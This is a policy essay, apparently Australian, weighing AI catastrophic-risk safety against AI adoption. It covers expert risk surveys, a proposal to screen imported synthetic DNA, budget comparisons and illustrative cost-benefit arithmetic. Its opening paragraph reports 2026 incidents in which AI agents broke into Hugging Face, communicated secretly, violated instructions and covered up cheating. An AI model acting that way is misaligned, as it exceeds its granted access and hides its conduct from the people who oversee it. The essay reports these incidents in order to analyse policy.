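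Two incidents in 2026 made the concern less theoretical. In June, the OpenAI agent accessed the Medicare statistics portal, and in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article sceptical of predictions of doom, reports that the agents in the July incident communicated secretly on message boards, violated instructions and covered up cheating. Both incidents are good evidence that developers can lose track of what their agents do, but much weaker evidence about the chance of mass death, which would require far more capable agents or much more dangerous targets.

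Other evidence concerns biological weapons. In May 2026, a group of experts and members of the public wrote to the agriculture minister, citing a study in which an AI model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. They also cited a survey that found only 3% of 375 AI tools for biology had any safeguards. But answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying it out, and many of those tools may be harmless.

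Experts have estimated the risk in surveys, though the best-known surveys predate the 2026 models. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer.

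In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median of 0.38%. For a disaster that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the specialists' estimate was 12% and the superforecasters' was about 2%. The superforecasters know less about AI, but nobody has shown that AI specialists are good at forecasting it.

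The campaign's own figures are weaker evidence. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) attributes an estimate of 10–50% to "leading AI researchers". The low end of that range equals the highest of the AI Impacts medians. Good Ancestors also surveyed 64 experts for a "stress test" of Australian law. Their median rating for a loss of control, if one happened, was "catastrophic", a term that Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025) uses for any event that kills more than 1,000 people or costs more than $20 billion. Such an event would be terrible, but a $20 billion loss is less than 1% of Australia's annual output and far from national breakdown.

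Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about one chance in 260 that everyone dies. Few governments would call that negligible if they believed it. But the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of eight, which makes it hard to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk.

### Screening synthetic DNA

Australia has little say in how an American company trains its models, but someone who wants to make a virus with a model's help also needs materials. Laboratories order custom strands of DNA and RNA, known as synthetic nucleic acids, from companies overseas. Scientists use them to develop vaccines and improve crops, but a criminal could use them to build a pathogen. In gene-synthesis screening, the supplier compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and, if it finds a match, checks who the customer is and why they want the sequence.

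On 4 May 2026, more than 125 people asked the agriculture minister, Julie Collins, to require such screening. They included the biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson, the philosopher Toby Ord, Kate Chaney and an employee of Anthropic. They argued that expertise used to be the main obstacle to making a biological weapon and that AI had lowered it, so controlling the materials now mattered more. According to the letter, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released with the emails, they wanted the minister's department to:

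- let permit holders import synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screen their orders, and check that those suppliers comply
- give priority to background checks on people who apply for the higher-risk permits
- review the wider rules, including those on DNA made in Australia and on benchtop machines that make it

The proposal is a good test of whether Australia can reduce catastrophic risk, because it does not depend on any AI company's cooperation. The signatories wrote that the Director of Biosecurity, who is in charge of the import rules, could add the condition immediately under existing law. Leading suppliers already screen voluntarily, so the rule would mainly affect those that don't.

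The burden of the measure also looks small, though the signatories overstated the case in writing that screening would add none for Australian researchers, businesses or the regulator. Officials would have to carry out more background checks and verify that foreign suppliers screen, and a university whose usual supplier does not screen would have to find another, possibly at a higher price.

It is less clear how much safer Australians would be. An import condition would not cover DNA made on a machine in Melbourne, and a virus built and released overseas could still reach Australia on a passenger flight. Most of the benefit therefore depends on other countries having similar rules. The signatories hoped that Australia would help establish a global norm, and noted that the United States, New Zealand, the European Union and Britain were taking steps on screening.

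Lack of money does not explain the delay. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* (2024) had already recommended the change to the import rules. In November 2025 the charity told an adviser to Charlton that the change would be "very achievable and free", and the adviser replied the same day that they had followed it up with the department. The National AI Plan, released 12 days later, mentioned a multi-agency group on synthetic biology and AI but did not introduce screening. In October 2026, UA.News reports, the Joint Committee asked the government to monitor the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons, which is a weaker measure than controlling imports.

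The decision belongs to the agriculture portfolio, but most of the people working on AI policy are in the industry and prime minister's departments. A minister mainly responsible for farms and fisheries may not see an AI risk as hers to manage, even though the National AI Plan makes regulators responsible for AI harms in their own fields.

### What companies would do anyway

A business that uses AI well keeps much of the benefit as profit, so many businesses will adopt it without government help. An AI developer, however, earns almost nothing extra for preventing a pandemic. If its carelessness helped to cause one, most of the victims would never have been its customers, and it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. Economists call such costs to outsiders externalities. They are a standard reason for governments to act, and a stronger reason to spend on preventing catastrophe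 than on promoting AI adoption.

Sadler made a similar point about who can manage the risk. In EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), he compared making Australian businesses responsible for flaws in a developer's model to telling drivers to install their own airbags.

Developers take some precautions without being forced to. Jay credits Anthropic with giving its tools to cyber defenders first, so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. But he considers it a failure of governments worldwide that people's security depends on such voluntary and costly decisions.

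Good Ancestors told Treasury that the world market for AI assurance, the business of checking that AI systems work safely, would reach $276 billion by 2030. If that is even roughly right, companies will pay for a great deal of safety work themselves, though mostly for work that protects them. A bank would hire someone to check that its chatbot doesn't give customers bad advice, but it has little reason to pay for a test of whether the underlying model could help a stranger make a virus.

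Campaigners also argue that distrust holds adoption back. Good Ancestors' *Australian AI Policy White Paper* advertises a "2.6x opportunity from higher trust". The number matches the ratio between the fast and slow scenarios in the report by Microsoft and the Tech Council. Those scenarios measure how quickly businesses adopt AI, whatever the reason, so the white paper attributes to trust a gain that also depends on skills, cost and other factors.

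This argument is a poor basis for equal priority, although it may appeal to a treasurer. Equal priority makes sense only if preventing a catastrophe is worth paying for in itself. If the government paid for safety only to increase adoption, it would choose safeguards that customers notice, such as labels on chatbots. It would have little reason to screen DNA imports, because hardly any customers would hear about the screening.

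### Equal money

The federal government does not publish a single account of what it spends on AI adoption and on catastrophic risk. The main sums announced since 2023 are these:

| Spending | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Help for businesses with quantum technology and AI (2023) | $102.2 million over five years | Mostly adoption and industry |
| Reshaped Centre and AI advisory body (2024) | $21.6 million over four years | Adoption, with some advice on risk |
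| AI in government (2025) | $225 million | Adoption by public bodies |
| Policy work and reviews of the law (2024) | $15.7 million over two years | Mostly everyday safety |
| National security risks from AI (2024) | $2.6 million over three years | Safety, including serious threats |
| The Institute (2025) | $29.9 million over four years | Everyday and catastrophic safety |

If only the two specialist bodies count, safety already receives more funding than adoption. The Institute's budget is almost 40% larger than the sum the Centre had to share with an advisory body that never met. The lead took time to appear because the Institute's budget for 2025–26 was only $3.5 million, according to AAP's *AI on a budget*, which leaves an average of $8.8 million for each of the next three years.

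The result reverses if the count includes the government's own use of AI. Adoption then gets about $247 million, more than eight times the Institute's budget. Adding the 2023 program brings the total to almost $350 million, nearly 12 times the Institute's budget. However, some of that money was for quantum technology, and the programs cover different years.

The wider count, which includes AI that departments buy for their staff, is the fairer measure of adoption policy because ministers want public bodies as well as businesses to use more AI, even if those purchases could be classed simply as equipment. By that measure, Australia is a long way from equal spending.

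Safety spending is just as hard to define. The Institute also deals with everyday harms, and if these took half its budget, only about $15 million would be left for catastrophic risk, less than the Centre's budget line. But in 2022 the government promised the Australian Signals Directorate $9.9 billion over ten years to expand its cyber and intelligence work. Some of that money will help stop attacks that use AI. Counting just 3% of the $9.9 billion as safety spending would put safety ahead of the Centre and the government's own AI program combined.

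Even without the directorate's money, a large increase for the Institute could put safety funding ahead of adoption funding. Chaney wants $100 million a year for the Institute, which she calls a rounding error in a federal budget of $735 billion. Over four years, that would come to $400 million, more than all the adoption programs in the table.

### Equal staff, attention and legal force

Equal money would not necessarily buy equal staff. Good Ancestors surveyed 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy about working at the Institute. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that the chance to do bold new work excited them, but they warned that red tape could keep the best people away. If Australia doubled the Institute's budget but kept slow hiring and public service pay, it might be unable to fill the jobs. The British institute employs more than 100 technical staff, but counting heads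 would also be misleading, since one specialist who can find a dangerous ability in a model may be as useful as several who can't.

Ministerial attention is harder to measure, but the released emails show that the campaigners had some of it. Charlton's office met Good Ancestors in November 2025. On 24 November an adviser asked to speak to the charity, which then supplied a supportive quotation about a safety institute. Ministers announced the Institute the next day. The charity has also raised other subjects with the office. In 2026 it sent a proposal to let companies train AI in Australia in exchange for a fee and other conditions. It told the office that the AI companies had "the stronger arguments overall" on copyright, provided the government dealt with the key risks. A meeting with a safety charity may therefore be partly about attracting investment.

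Equal legal force makes little sense as a goal. No law requires a business to adopt AI, and the Centre's guidance is voluntary, so a safety policy with the same legal force would not be binding. Good Ancestors wants binding duties for frontier developers, but its *Mandatory Guardrails* argues that a single set of duties for every developer and deployer would regulate some too heavily and others too lightly. If Parliament passes the duties that ministers announced in November 2026, policy on catastrophic risk will have more legal force than adoption policy, even if it still gets much less money.

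### What a 1% gain is worth

The calculation below uses illustrative numbers, not forecasts, to show what the two aims would have to achieve to be equally valuable.

An adoption policy that raised the Productivity Commission's estimated gain of $116 billion a year by 1% would be worth $1.16 billion a year. Suppose a catastrophe would cost Australia $267 billion, a tenth of its annual output of $2.67 trillion. A safety policy would be worth as much as the adoption policy if it reduced the chance of that loss in any given year by 0.43 percentage points (1.16 ÷ 267), or about 1 in 230.

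Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

| Assumption changed | Cut in the yearly chance that would match |
|---|---|
| None | 0.43 percentage points |
| The adoption policy adds 0.1%, not 1% | 0.043 |
| The total gain from AI is $26 billion, the Commission's low figure | 0.10 |
| The catastrophe costs 1% of a year's output | 4.3 |
| It costs half of a year's output | 0.087 |
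| It costs a tenth of output every year for ten years | 0.043 |

The starting example favours adoption more than it first appears. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% over a decade, it is about 0.1% a year, so no policy could cut it by 0.43 percentage points. Eliminating the risk would be worth $267 million a year, less than a quarter of the value of the adoption policy. But if the damage lasted for ten years, eliminating the risk would be worth $2.67 billion a year, more than twice the value of the adoption policy. Which policy is worth more therefore depends on how long a country would take to recover, and surveys of AI researchers cannot establish that.

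Counting only lost output also leaves out most of what is bad about mass death. If the catastrophe killed 100,000 Australians and the government valued each life at $5.5 million, close to the figure its agencies use when they assess regulations, the deaths would add $550 billion to the loss. The total loss would be about three times as large, so the required cut in the yearly chance of catastrophe would be about a third as large. A calculation based on one country's GDP is not useful for assessing human extinction.

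The main weakness is that nobody knows what any particular program achieves. The Centre's $5.4 million a year would pay for itself if it raised the $116 billion gain by 0.005%. The Institute's $7.5 million would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a $267 billion loss by 1 in about 36,000. If screening DNA imports cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), it would pay for itself if it reduced that chance by 1 in about 53,000. All three might easily be worth the money, but that doesn't mean they should get equal funding.

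### What a middle power can do

One objection to equal priority is that Australian spending would change little, because companies build the leading models overseas and Australia is a small market for them. But the foreign minister, Penny Wong, told the Senate in November 2026 that Australia had shaped the international order before, in nonproliferation and online safety, and intended to do so again with AI, according to Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns*.

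Nonproliferation is her better example. Australia brought together the Australia Group in 1985, and its members still coordinate export controls on materials that could go into chemical and biological weapons. But those countries made the materials, so they could refuse to sell them. Australia does not make the chips or models that frontier AI depends on, so it would have to offer something else, such as expertise. Participants in a Minderoo Foundation discussion identified AI testing as an area where the country could gain influence, according to the foundation's *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report*.

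Britain's institute is a world leader, but the House of Commons committee found that its work still depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, the Society for Computers & Law reports. An Australian institute would probably not get more cooperation without legal backing. The government has more control at home, where it can protect hospitals and power stations from attack and decide what DNA people may import.

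A related objection is that Australia's allies are already doing the work. If British testers find a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, Australians are safer without paying anything. The House of Commons committee wants a new regulator that could pause dangerous training and block a model's release, which would also protect people outside Britain. This is a good reason not to repeat British tests, but Britain will not inspect parcels arriving in Sydney. If every smaller country relied on its allies, those allies would have to do all the work. Relying on them would also leave Australia with the dependence that The Strategist warned against.

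### Would it push out present harms?

Others complained before Newland that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI already hurts. Information Age's *Does AI pose the same threat as nuclear war* quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who in 2023 accused AI leaders of shouting "Look a monster!" to distract people from data theft, wasted energy and bias. Companies do have a reason to prefer a debate about future machines to one about their current products.

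But concern about catastrophe does not seem to have delayed Australia's response to present harms. The reforms to privacy and automated decision-making were already overdue when the Institute was created.

The conflict is more serious inside the Institute. Noetel and Saeri want it to concentrate on frontier risks. Noetel's reason, according to Australians for AI Safety, is that other parts of government already deal with current risks and promote adoption. This division of labour is sensible if those other parts do their jobs. It does not help someone rejected by a biased lending tool if the regulators lack the staff to investigate and the Institute has no time to help them.

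### Are the probabilities guesswork?

The Breakthrough Journal article criticises quoting a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the chance that AI will lead to disaster. Written by people who have spent much of their careers challenging predictions of environmental catastrophe, it argues for examining the actual pathways to a disaster and the assumptions behind any number. It also argues that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit, and that the useful remedies are closer at hand. The article claims no special expertise in AI and accepts that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with it.

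Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are weak. There have not been enough AI catastrophes to measure how often they happen, so an estimate of 5% expresses a researcher's judgement. But uncertainty does not make the danger small, and homeowners insure against fire without knowing the exact chance that their own house will burn down.

Their advice also supports some of what the campaigners want. Screening DNA orders addresses a specific pathway, in which a malicious person gets instructions from an AI system and materials from a supplier. A minister can judge whether screening is worth doing without settling on a p(doom). Deciding whether all work on catastrophic risk deserves as much money as adoption would be much harder, because that decision depends on the probability estimates the authors distrust.

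### Why equal shares?

A large danger that Australia can reduce doesn't necessarily warrant the same budget as adoption. A government gets the most from its money by putting each extra dollar where it would achieve the most, which would lead to an equal split only by coincidence. With another $10 million, the Institute might hire testers to examine a danger it had ignored, or it might fail to fill the jobs. The Centre might use the same money to help hundreds of small firms use AI safely, or to train people who would have learned anyway.

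The costs of safety work and adoption programs also differ. Suppose all the useful work Australia could do on catastrophic risk cost $60 million a year, and useful adoption programs cost $200 million. Raising safety spending to $200 million would waste most of the increase, and cutting adoption spending to $60 million would give up benefits without making anyone safer. If the figures were reversed, equal funding would leave dangerous gaps in safety.

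Defenders of equal priority could reply that nobody knows what the next dollar would achieve, so an equal split is a fair place to start. Early work on a neglected problem also tends to achieve the most, because nobody has yet done the easiest and most useful things. That is a reason to give the Institute more money, but it doesn't justify any particular ratio. The adoption total is also a poor benchmark, since it would jump if the government bought AI software for another department.

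Equal consideration is a more defensible version of the idea. When ministers examined a program to promote AI, they would also examine the case for reducing catastrophic risk, with the same quality of advice and before dividing the money. The result might be a large budget for testing models or a small change to an import permit. Collins could have applied that standard to the letter about DNA in May 2026 without taking any money from the Centre.
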